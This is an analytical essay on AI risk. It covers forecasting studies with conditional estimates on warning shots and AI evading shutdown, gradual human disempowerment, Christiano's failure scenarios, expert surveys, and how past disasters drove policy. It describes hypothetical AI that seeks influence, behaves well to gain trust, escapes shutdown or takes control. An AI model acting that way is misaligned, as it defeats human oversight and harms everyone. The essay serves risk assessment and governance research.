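*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project the institute ran in April and May 2023. The project brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, to work out together why they disagreed about AI risk. Over eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

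They forecast existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition, too, is narrower than disempowerment, and one concerned participant lowered their estimate after deciding that part of it was for AI takeover rather than existential catastrophe.

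The discussion changed estimates very little. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. This may be the best evidence in either study that a response to AI risk can lower people's estimates, because these three had seen a response begin rather than imagined one. But GPT-4 demonstrated capability rather than a failure, and they were judging the response after only a few months.

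The participants also made conditional forecasts about events by 2030. The table gives the medians for some of them.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Concerned: risk if not | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Sceptics: risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating warning shots (10-minute forecast) | 9% | 37% | 23% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots (one-hour forecast) | 5% | 17% | 23% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
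| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI | 30% | 30% | 18% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Governments enforce an international pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 22% | 0.09% | 0.10% |

"Escalating warning shots" are two separate events in which AI kills large numbers of people, more in the second than in the first. When the concerned participants spent about an hour on this question, their median estimate of the risk was lower if the disasters happened than if they didn't. This is surprising because a second, larger disaster suggests that people hadn't responded well enough to the first. Some participants presumably thought that two disasters would force governments to act.

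However, the same group gave the opposite answer when they spent only ten minutes on the question. The longer forecast probably deserves a little more weight. Only 11 people answered, and the two medians in each pair may come from different people. The researchers also asked only for the risk if the event happened, and calculated the risk if it didn't from each person's other answers.

The sceptics' estimates rose in both versions, thirteenfold in the longer one. They had argued that AI was unlikely to do much harm by 2030 and that society would respond well if it did. Two escalating disasters would show they were wrong on both points. But they gave such disasters only about a 0.2% chance, so the question scored very low on value of information.

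The concerned participants explained their reasoning most fully on the question of whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or another organisation with similar aims would catch the behaviour by 2030. One participant would add ten percentage points to a 35% estimate because the discovery would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Another would be slightly less worried if testers were good enough to catch the behaviour by then. A third expected both a better policy response and less time, and had no idea "how it all washes out". The group's median was only about two points higher with the discovery than without it, but some individual estimates differed by more, in both directions.

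Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that participants could read a conditional question in two ways. They could consider only what the event would cause, or everything it would imply about the world in 2030. Most seem to have done the second. Someone could therefore believe that AI regulation reduces risk and still raise their estimate on learning that it had passed, since governments might have passed it only because AI had become alarming. Similarly, the low figure for an international pause may not be due only to the pause, because a world where countries can agree on one is probably safer in other ways too.

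The question about testers did the most to bring the two groups together, but its effect was small. In the median pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant, the answer would narrow the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5. Most of that narrowing would come from concerned participants lowering their estimates if testers found nothing by 2030.

Each group expected to learn the most by 2030 from whether people like themselves changed their minds. The concerned group would put the risk at 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, and at 32% if they didn't. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate in response to those researchers, but would change it a lot if other superforecasters became worried. A warning shot might therefore have to convince the people each group trusts before it convinced the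 group.

### What the forecasters said about speed

Nobody in either study estimated the risk separately for fast and slow takeoffs, but two questions in the adversarial collaboration come fairly close. The first was whether, by 2030, the computation needed to match the best AI performance in a major field would fall a hundredfold within a month. Both groups tended to see this as a sign that AI was improving itself. The concerned group gave it a 15% chance and put the risk at 32% if it happened and 23% if it didn't. The sceptics put the risk at 0.30% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. Both groups therefore associated very fast progress with more risk, though the concerned group's estimate was only about 1.4 times as high if it happened.

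The second question was whether the economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group put the risk at 26% if it did and 20% if it didn't, while the sceptics put it at 0.5% and 0.1%. One concerned participant would lower their estimate after a year like that, because it would mean people had survived the arrival of extremely capable AI. An economy growing at 15% a year takes about five years to double, which is too slow even for Christiano's slow takeoff. The question therefore tests for an AI boom but can't distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one.

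The participants in the adversarial collaboration considered these events one at a time, so their answers don't show whether a warning would matter more in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. In the first study, seven superforecasters did consider combinations of four events, though none of the four measures takeoff speed. The events were the administrative and power-seeking warnings, feasible extinction-level pathogens, and mass deaths with an ineffectual response. The superforecasters' average risk estimate had risen to 0.94% by then, and it would be about ten times as high if all four events happened and less than a third as high if none did.

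### What other surveys add

Larger surveys have mostly produced estimates of overall risk. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. Like the superforecasters' 1% for Carlsmith's argument, these figures are not conditional on takeoff speed or a warning, and they predate the agent incidents of 2026.

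The 3% is also a useful check on the experts in *Conditional Trees*, who averaged about 17%. A few very high numbers tend to pull an average above the median, but much of the difference comes from whom the researchers asked. They found experts through their funders and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 they interviewed put the risk above 10%.

Nobody knows how accurate the participants' forecasts for 2100 are. Conditional forecasts are even harder, and participants often contradicted themselves at first. For example, someone might put the chance of extinction at 1%, the chance of a warning shot at 20%, and the chance of extinction after a warning shot at 10%, but the last two numbers imply a total chance of extinction of at least 2%. The researchers caught errors like this and asked participants to revise their answers, which makes the forecasts consistent but not necessarily accurate.

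The two groups in the adversarial collaboration disagreed much less when they looked further ahead and considered more kinds of harm. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause a bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human wellbeing.

Both groups also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and the typical sceptic expected it to happen eventually. This is the closest thing to disempowerment in the two studies, though not all participants thought it would be bad. It could also happen gradually, without any of the warning shots the researchers asked about.

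## Gradual disempowerment, where no single event gives warning

Most of the estimates so far are about AI systems taking control from people. People might also hand over control gradually, for reasons that seem sensible at each step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked and none schemed against anyone. If they are right, a slow takeoff could give people years to act without any event that shows they need to.

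### Why it matters that institutions need people

Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters at least as much that these institutions can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders. Nobody has ever seen a state that could do without people, so we can easily underestimate how much this need protects us.

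The closest existing cases are "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. They depend less on taxing their citizens, and they can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But they still need people to staff the police and the ministries, and AI could remove that need too. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that being needed limits how bad people's lives can get.

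The economy depends on people in a similar way. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do the rest. If AI can do the rest too, most income will stop going to workers, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want to buy. A company that insists on human review of every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, so people can lose their role even if nobody dislikes them. Duvenaud expects that putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation will eventually seem as irresponsible as letting a child do it.

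Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas used to need people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write for one another could keep such an ideology going. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", the moody, sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts entered later models' training data, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

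### From wages to votes to income

Kulveit and colleagues expect each of these changes to make the others worse. The example below, which starts with taxes, uses invented numbers and leaves out what people earn from owning shares.

| | Before AI | After AI replaces most workers |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 270 |
| Revenue from a 30% tax on wages | 18 | 9 |
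| Revenue from a 20% tax on profits | 8 | 54 |
| Share of this revenue that comes from wages | 69% | 14% |
| Government payments to people | 0 | 40 |
| Wages plus payments | 60 | 70 |
| Wages plus payments, as a share of output | 60% | 23% |

People are slightly richer at the end, so they may not feel that anything has gone wrong. But the government now gets most of its money from AI instead of from their work, so it has less reason to pay for schools or to worry about strikes. People can still vote, but officials who ignore the vote, or slowly change the rules around it, no longer put the government's income at risk. If AI also does most police and military work, they needn't worry much about a revolt either.

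The payments are the obvious remedy for lost wages, but they also make people depend on the government. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The state solves the economic problem, but the outcome then depends on whether it continues to care about its citizens. Duvenaud thinks many people would become more or less full-time activists, since the only way to get richer would be to persuade the government to give their group more. A government under this constant pressure might well try to limit their influence.

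Meanwhile, AI companies would have 270 units of profit to spend on lobbying for lower taxes. They could correctly point out that other countries tax them less. If the government cuts the taxes, the payments shrink, and people have even less money to oppose the next cut.

It is hard to say when in this story anyone should sound an alarm, because layoffs, tax cuts and tighter budgets are all ordinary events. Wages could even rise at first. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while AI takes over some of the work, then collapse before it has taken over all of it. Anyone watching wages for signs of trouble would therefore see none until quite late.

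Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses can pay more for them. Absolute disempowerment would alarm almost everyone, but in this scenario it comes after people have lost most of their ability to do anything about it.

### Christiano's gradual and sudden failures

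Christiano described a similar decline in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In its first scenario, AI makes society much better at reaching easily measured goals but helps far less with goals that are hard to measure. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints may end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Investors may "own" very profitable companies while advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has the effect they wanted.

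For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct without AI that is also pursuing measurable goals. Christiano expects real disagreement about whether things are going badly, since people will be getting richer. There may never be a moment when most people agree that something has gone wrong.

The second scenario is sudden. Training produces some AI systems that want influence and behave well in order to gain it. They spread through companies, governments and armies until people could no longer recover if many of the systems failed at once. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a chain of failures, and the systems stop cooperating because they have more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to behave well.

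Even this scenario may come without much warning. Christiano expects occasional disasters along the way, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But he points out that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. Competent engineers could make a disaster less likely in any given year while also preventing the medium-sized failures that would have persuaded governments to take more expensive precautions.

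The two scenarios can also happen one after the other. Gradual automation creates the dependence that makes a sudden collapse unrecoverable, and Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a slow weakening of people's hold on the state, followed by a coup or some other rapid seizure of power. One commenter on *What failure looks like* warned against imagining the gradual scenario as peaceful, because by the end any effective army would consist of robots, and people who finally objected would face a military force they couldn't defeat.

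Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if researchers succeed in building AI that tries to do what people intend, whereas Christiano was describing what happens if researchers fail.

### Whether ownership, votes and loyal AI would protect people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that keeping their property may not be enough for people to keep their power when AI does the work. They use an example from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. The English landed aristocracy owned most of what mattered before the industrial revolution, and still lost power to entrepreneurs who grew rich from factories. But the aristocrats' wealth was mostly in land. Someone who owned a little of every company would do much better, at least if new AI companies sold shares to the public. The bigger problem with relying on property is that most people own very little, and those who own a lot depend on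 courts and police to enforce their claims.

Some economists would also object that people can always find work, because even a worker who is worse than AI at everything can profitably do whatever they are least bad at. Duvenaud accepts this in principle. But a company may decide that someone slow and unreliable isn't worth hiring at any wage, and any wage it did offer could be too low to live on.

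A more serious answer is that loyal AI advisers could warn people in time. If everyone had an adviser that shared their goals and understood politics better than any lobbyist, it could tell them that a harmless-looking tax reform would take away their influence in ten years. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. In an online discussion of the paper, he also agreed that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough to prevent disempowerment.

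He gives two reasons why it might not be. First, people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as when countries drift towards a war that none of them wants. Second, governments may not let citizens have fully loyal AI. Most people would want AI to refuse to help a terrorist build a bomb, but a government could use similar rules to stop it from helping people organise a very effective protest. Officials would then have AI that did whatever they asked, while everyone else had a restricted version.

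The first reason seems weaker the better AI is at negotiating. Many coordination problems persist because talks are slow and the parties don't trust each other's promises, and AI might help with both. The second reason is harder to answer, and the outcome may depend on whether people secure a right to loyal AI before governments stop needing people.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual disempowerment scenarios treat people as passive. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which losing influence leads to further losses, but very few in which it provokes people to resist. Jedlička thinks such resistance is common in history. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Film and television writers have already gone on strike for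 rules on AI. Jedlička also notes that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government controls its companies more tightly. Humans might lose influence quickly in some countries and slowly in others, and some countries might reverse the loss.

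Kulveit and colleagues have a reply to each point, though neither is decisive. The first is that the machine-breakers mostly failed, as Jedlička partly concedes when he says their direct effect was often short-lived, and that an AI-run police force could stop a modern revolt before it started. But this works only once the police no longer need many humans, and a serious revolt could come well before then. The second is that a country that protects its people by using less AI may fall behind richer and better-armed rivals. Jedlička is persuasive that the decline would be uneven and meet opposition, but he doesn't show that the opposition would win. The conflict he forecasts between people who depend on AI companies and people whom AI has left behind could also end badly.

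The most important question is probably how long people could still reverse the process. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he thinks they eventually couldn't. By then, people would have no other way to run things, the AI systems would be able to stop them, and nearly everyone doing anything in the world (mostly AI systems) would want to carry on.

### How likely researchers think it is

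In August 2020, researchers asked 135 prominent people in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among several ways it could have happened. They received 75 replies and published the results in 2021. These are the average answers, which add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| How the catastrophe happened | Average share |
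|---|---|
| One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| Christiano's sudden scenario: influence-seeking systems fail together | 16% |
| Christiano's gradual scenario: AI pursues easily measured goals | 18% |
| War made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse of AI | 26% |
| Something else | 25% |

The 18% is a share of the total risk, not the chance that people will gradually lose control. Someone who thought AI had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe would therefore give this scenario 1.8%. The question described people losing only "some" influence over the future, which is less than disempowerment, though respondents were told to assume that the result was an existential catastrophe.

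Individual estimates varied widely around these averages. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and the median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The respondents mostly worked at organisations that study AI risk, and they answered more than two years before ChatGPT came out. The survey is still useful evidence that these specialists, as a group, didn't regard a sudden takeover by one system as the main danger.

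A share of catastrophes also can't show how much a warning would help. A scenario could have a large share because it begins often, even though people usually stop it, or because people almost never stop it, even though it begins rarely. Suppose one kind of danger arises in 40% of futures and people stop it three times out of four, while another arises in 10% and they never stop it. Each leads to catastrophe in 10% of futures, so their shares are equal, even though people's responses already prevent most of the harm from the first and none from the second.

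Kulveit and colleagues don't give a probability themselves, but they quote one from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch (2024), *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, gives a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out as a result. It gives a further 50% chance that people survive that danger, then gradually give control of the Earth to AI and die out from causes such as pollution, resource depletion or war. Together, these estimates imply about a 77% chance (50 divided by 65) of the second outcome if humanity survives the first danger.

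Critch thinks most of the gradual risk falls between 2030 and 2040, when extinction would become inevitable, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. The most obvious warnings could therefore come years too late to prevent it. His numbers are far higher than most estimates, cover only extinction, and are personal judgements rather than the output of a model.

One commenter on Critch's post doubted that the two dangers are separate, because AI that could run a whole economy without people would probably also make it easy to kill everyone quickly. Critch agreed that a quick loss of control was the more likely cause of any extinction completed within about a decade, but his forecast runs to 2050. Another commenter pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. They would mainly need to agree that extinction was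 coming and on what to do about it. If the process took many years, AI could help them with both.

Duvenaud is nearly as pessimistic as Critch. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of his August 2025 interview with Duvenaud, Duvenaud gives a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. That figure covers every route to doom, so it isn't an estimate of the risk from gradual disempowerment alone. Carlsmith's 5% mostly excludes gradual disempowerment, because his premises require AI systems to seek power in ways that nobody intended.

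### More time without an alarm

People are less likely to use the extra time in a slow takeoff if nothing alarms them. In the invented example that introduced the formula for combining speed and warning, 80% of slow takeoffs came with a warning. If only 20% did, and nothing else changed, the risk in a slow takeoff would rise from 12% to 18%, and the overall risk from 19.8% to 24%. A fast takeoff would still be much riskier, at 38%, but slow takeoffs would now account for slightly more than half of the total risk.

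None of this is a reason to prefer a fast takeoff. Christiano thinks both of his scenarios are worse when progress is fast, though he is "scared even if we have several years". Extra years help most if people still have some leverage during them. If people have a 5% chance each year of passing reforms that permanently secure their influence, they have a 64% chance of succeeding within 20 years. But if that yearly chance shrinks by a fifth every year as governments come to need people less, the chance of ever succeeding is only about 22%, and nearly all of it comes in the first ten years. If slower progress means the yearly chance shrinks by only a tenth each year, the total rises to about 40%.

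Without a dramatic event, people would need some other way to notice that they were losing influence. The "administrative disempowerment" question in the forecasting studies wouldn't cover this, because people could lose their influence without anyone freezing their bank accounts or throwing out their votes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of output that goes to workers, the share that goes to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how complicated new laws have become. A government could commit in advance to act when one of these measures crossed a threshold, much as AI companies might agree to stop when a system fails a test.

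A falling wage share is ambiguous evidence of disempowerment, because the share would also fall if AI did the work and people lived happily on the proceeds with their rights intact. Companies that profited from AI would have reason to say the country was heading for that future, and for some years they might be right. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's role to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the harder companies and rival governments will try to get around it. A government that limited AI because of the wage statistics would be asking voters to give up some of the income from AI before any sudden disaster had convinced them that limits were needed.

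## Past disasters and what made governments respond

Gradual disempowerment might never produce an event that alarms anyone, but even an obvious disaster doesn't guarantee an adequate response. Writers on AI governance often look for guidance in four earlier warnings: the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer, and COVID-19. Governments adopted two treaties within five months of Chernobyl but took more than five years to adopt one after COVID-19 emerged, even though the pandemic killed far more people.

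### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Instruments indicated that the valve had closed, so the operators misunderstood the problem and cut back the emergency water. The reactor partly melted, but hardly any radiation escaped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

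About 140,000 people fled anyway. Officials had contradicted one another in public, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days before the Three Mile Island accident.

The accident permanently changed the American nuclear industry. The NRC required plants to report serious events immediately, overhauled operator training and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. NEI, the industry's trade body, says in *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* that nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months to raise safety standards. INPO inspects plants and compares their results, so a badly run plant embarrasses its owners in front of their peers. Power companies cancelled many planned reactors, and the NRC did not approve construction of another until 2012, although orders had already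 fallen sharply before the accident.

No treaty followed, because the harm and the failures that caused it were confined to the United States. Other countries still learned from the accident. France improved its control rooms and began regular emergency drills, according to NucNet's *Three Mile Island Led to Sweeping and Permanent Changes*. The accident also sped up a plan by the UN-affiliated International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to send safety review teams to nuclear plants. The teams started work in 1982 but visit only when a country invites them.

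A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986 and sent fallout across much of Europe. The Soviet government kept quiet until two days later, when workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation and Sweden demanded an explanation. On 21 May, the IAEA's board decided to have government experts draft two agreements, according to the agency's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Governments adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

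The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a country to report the time, place and nature of any accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border. It took effect a month after its adoption. The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, which has 131 parties according to the OECD NEA, sets up a system for requesting emergency help. The IAEA points out that each country still decides for itself whether to give any.

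Five months is extraordinarily fast for a treaty, but the drafters had earlier work to build on. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) and its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) already covered the same subjects, and the board told the drafters to take them into account. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1986), the agency's members called for emergency assistance agreements in 1964, 22 years before the assistance treaty, and received model texts in 1967. Before Chernobyl, the only such agreement the agency had concluded with member states was a Nordic one from 1963.

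The agency had other advantages. The Soviet Union was already a member, and both sides in the Cold War trusted its experts. Getting Soviet officials to attend a conference called by a Western government would have been much harder.

But the treaties did very little to prevent another Chernobyl. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a 1988 report by the US Congress's auditors, notes that they don't cover the safe operation of reactors or the prevention of accidents. Governments didn't adopt a binding convention on nuclear plant safety until 1994. A similar pair of treaties on AI would oblige a country to tell its neighbours that a dangerous system had escaped, but wouldn't stop companies from building one.

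Three Mile Island also influenced the response to Chernobyl. After the 1986 accident, nuclear operators from around the world set up their own association and modelled it on INPO, the body the US nuclear industry had created after Three Mile Island. Anyone assessing the effects of Three Mile Island in 1985 would have missed this one.

### The ozone hole and COVID-19

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers lobbied against restrictions for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. Every country has since joined, and together they have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared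 with 1990 levels.

Much of the work on an agreement to limit CFCs came before the discovery of the ozone hole. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had been working toward one for years. The chemical company DuPont had once opposed limits but had come to see that it could profit from substitutes. The Reagan administration usually disliked regulation but pushed for a strong treaty, partly because the scientific evidence had convinced Secretary of State George Shultz.

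Governments also acted before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. They started with modest limits that they could tighten later. This approach might suit AI, since nobody knows exactly which limits would be needed. But tightening limits takes years, and a fast takeoff might not leave enough time.

Governments had several warnings before COVID-19. SARS spread to many countries in 2003 before health workers contained it, and in 2005 governments responded by strengthening the rules on reporting outbreaks. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 led to many calls for better preparation but no new binding agreement.

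COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement in 2025. The agreement is legally binding, but the organisation has no direct power to enforce it. The United States stayed out, and negotiators postponed the rules for sharing dangerous pathogens. Governments have also done surprisingly little practical work to prepare for the next pandemic, such as stockpiling protective equipment, testing sewage for new diseases and cleaning the air in public buildings.

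Ignorance doesn't explain this, because scientists shared the virus's genome and developed vaccines remarkably quickly. Rich countries then bought a disproportionate share of the vaccines. The United States and China turned the virus's origin into a political dispute, which made it harder for them to cooperate on anything else.

In these cases, the number of deaths poorly predicted the size of the response. The Three Mile Island accident transformed the nuclear industry even though it harmed almost nobody, while many countries were only somewhat better prepared after COVID-19 killed millions.

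### Why some crises change policy

The political scientist John Kingdon explains this with the "policy window". He thinks major policy changes happen when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable solution ready, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. Windows close quickly, so a lot depends on what he calls policy entrepreneurs, who already have a proposal and push it when a window opens. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, played this part in the ozone negotiations.

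AI has already had at least one such window. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months of its release in November 2022, and many politicians began to pay attention to AI. EU legislators amended the draft AI Act, and several governments set up institutes to test advanced models. But the 2023 international summit at Bletchley Park produced only a non-binding declaration. People had recognised a problem, but no draft treaty was ready and there was little agreement about what one should contain.

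Preparation and takeoff speed both matter, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that in any year there is a 1 in 5 chance that people recognise the danger from AI, a 1 in 2 chance that a workable proposal exists, and a 1 in 3 chance that the politics are favourable. If these are independent, all three coincide in one year out of 30 on average.

| Length of takeoff | Chance of at least one window | Chance if a proposal is always ready |
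|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 7% |
| 10 years | 29% | 50% |

The numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is unrealistic because a frightening event can both reveal the problem and change the politics. Still, having a proposal ready helps at either speed, though it doesn't make up for having only one year.

*Preparing for a Warning Shot* also argues for planning ahead. Governments tend to react to problems rather than anticipate them, and their response to a warning could be useful or harmful. If they decide on a response beforehand, panic and commercial pressure will influence it less.

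Kingdon's account applies to policy in general, but international agreements seem to need more than it describes. These four cases suggest five conditions that make an agreement more likely after a disaster.

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An existing institution that can bring countries together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clear cause | Yes | Yes | Not settled at first | Disputed origin |
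| Harm that crosses borders | Almost none | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Governments whose interests are aligned | Little reason to cooperate | Yes | Yes, by 1987 | Only partly |
| A solution that is ready to use | Yes, but a domestic one | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| International result | No treaty | Two treaties in 5 months | A treaty in 2 years | A weak treaty in over 5 years |

AI would do badly on several of these today. No international body for AI has the IAEA's combination of technical knowledge and ability to draft treaties and bring rivals together. The cause of an AI disaster could also be hard to establish, whereas fallout from a reactor is much easier to trace. If an AI system crashed a financial market, investigators would have to work out whether the model had misbehaved, a bank had used it carelessly, or a criminal had manipulated it.

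These response times are also long compared with some takeoffs that forecasters consider plausible. Davidson's main forecast gave a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than three months and a 25% chance of one shorter than a year. If the warning came at the start of a three-month takeoff, even the Chernobyl treaties would have come two months after it ended. A one-year takeoff would have left time for those treaties and for INPO, but not for the Montreal Protocol. Governments facing a fast takeoff would need either an earlier warning or an agreement already in force.

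### A pandemic or a cyberattack caused with AI

The 2026 post on warning shots grades hypothetical disasters on whether each would lead people to restrain AI development. It uses eight criteria but gives no grades for one of them, response availability, because whether a policy is ready depends little on which disaster happens. The table below applies all eight to a pandemic that someone starts with help from AI and to an AI-assisted cyberattack on a service such as electricity or water.

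| Criterion | What it requires | Pandemic | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Plausible, since AI already helps more people do dangerous biology | Plausible, since criminals and governments already attack infrastructure |
| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible | Doubtful, because it could overwhelm governments | Probably |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes, if people lose a service they need |
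| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Yes | Doubtful, if attacks get worse gradually |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their minds | Yes | Only if it is unusually severe |
| Attribution | People blame AI | Doubtful | Fairly likely |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Response availability | A suitable policy is ready, with influential supporters | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

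It would be hard to prove that AI had anything to do with the pandemic. An AI company could search its records for a conversation about the pathogen, but it may have kept only the conversations that its safety filters flagged. Filters that failed to stop the conversation may also have failed to flag it. A careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts or use a model that no company monitors. A company that found evidence would also have good reason to keep quiet about it.

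A pandemic could even make it harder to govern AI, because officials might spend years dealing with the disease while AI companies carried on much as before.

Cyberattacks are easier to connect to AI. After a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, investigators found signs of AI agents, including code changes made faster than people could make them. In another operation in 2025, Anthropic discovered that attackers were using its Claude Code tool to do most of the work.

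Cyberattacks have a different weakness, in that people may get used to them. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside the security industry remember it. A 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States, made a much bigger impression. The hackers never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol. People seem to notice disruption to their own lives more than technical damage.

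Either disaster could increase investment in AI. After a pandemic, governments would want AI to design vaccines and detect suspicious orders for DNA, and companies would be eager to sell it, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts. Anthropic argued similarly after the 2025 hacking operation that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. If a foreign government were behind the attack, people would probably be angrier with that government than with AI, and might want more powerful AI to use against it.

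After an AI disaster, the profitable remedy may be more AI. By contrast, nobody responded to Chernobyl by asking for more reactors as protection, and the makers of CFCs could support limits once they had something else to sell. More AI may be a reasonable response to a pandemic or cyberattack caused by people misusing AI, since better defences could save many lives. But those defences would do little to stop a misaligned system from taking control.

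The post concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, and that people shouldn't wait for one. But it counts only backlash against further AI development as a success, because it starts from the view that governments should stop the development of more powerful AI. Someone who thinks strict testing would be enough could consider more kinds of response adequate.

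A list of eight requirements can also make success look less likely than it is. Soares made a similar complaint about Carlsmith's six premises. If an event has an independent 70% chance of meeting each requirement, it has about a 6% chance of meeting all eight. But several requirements are likely to be met together, since sudden events are usually surprising. There may also be more than one event, and with ten independent events, the chance that at least one meets all eight requirements is about 45%. A slow takeoff would leave more time for ten events, although people might have stopped paying attention by the tenth.

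### What four cases can show

Four cases are far too few to establish which of the five conditions matter. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and four cases cover at most four of those. Chernobyl and the ozone hole met nearly all of the conditions, so we can't tell from them whether a treaty requires all five or only one or two.

Writers chose these cases because they are famous, well documented and already familiar in debates about AI, so they are not a random sample. Disasters that led to no government response are less likely to become famous, so a list like this may make governments look more responsive than they are. It also leaves out agreements that governments negotiated before any disaster had happened, such as the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty.

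The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan complicates the pattern. It received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was there to organise a response, but the accident led only to a non-binding plan. This may have been because less of the harm crossed borders, or because the treaties that followed Chernobyl were already in force.

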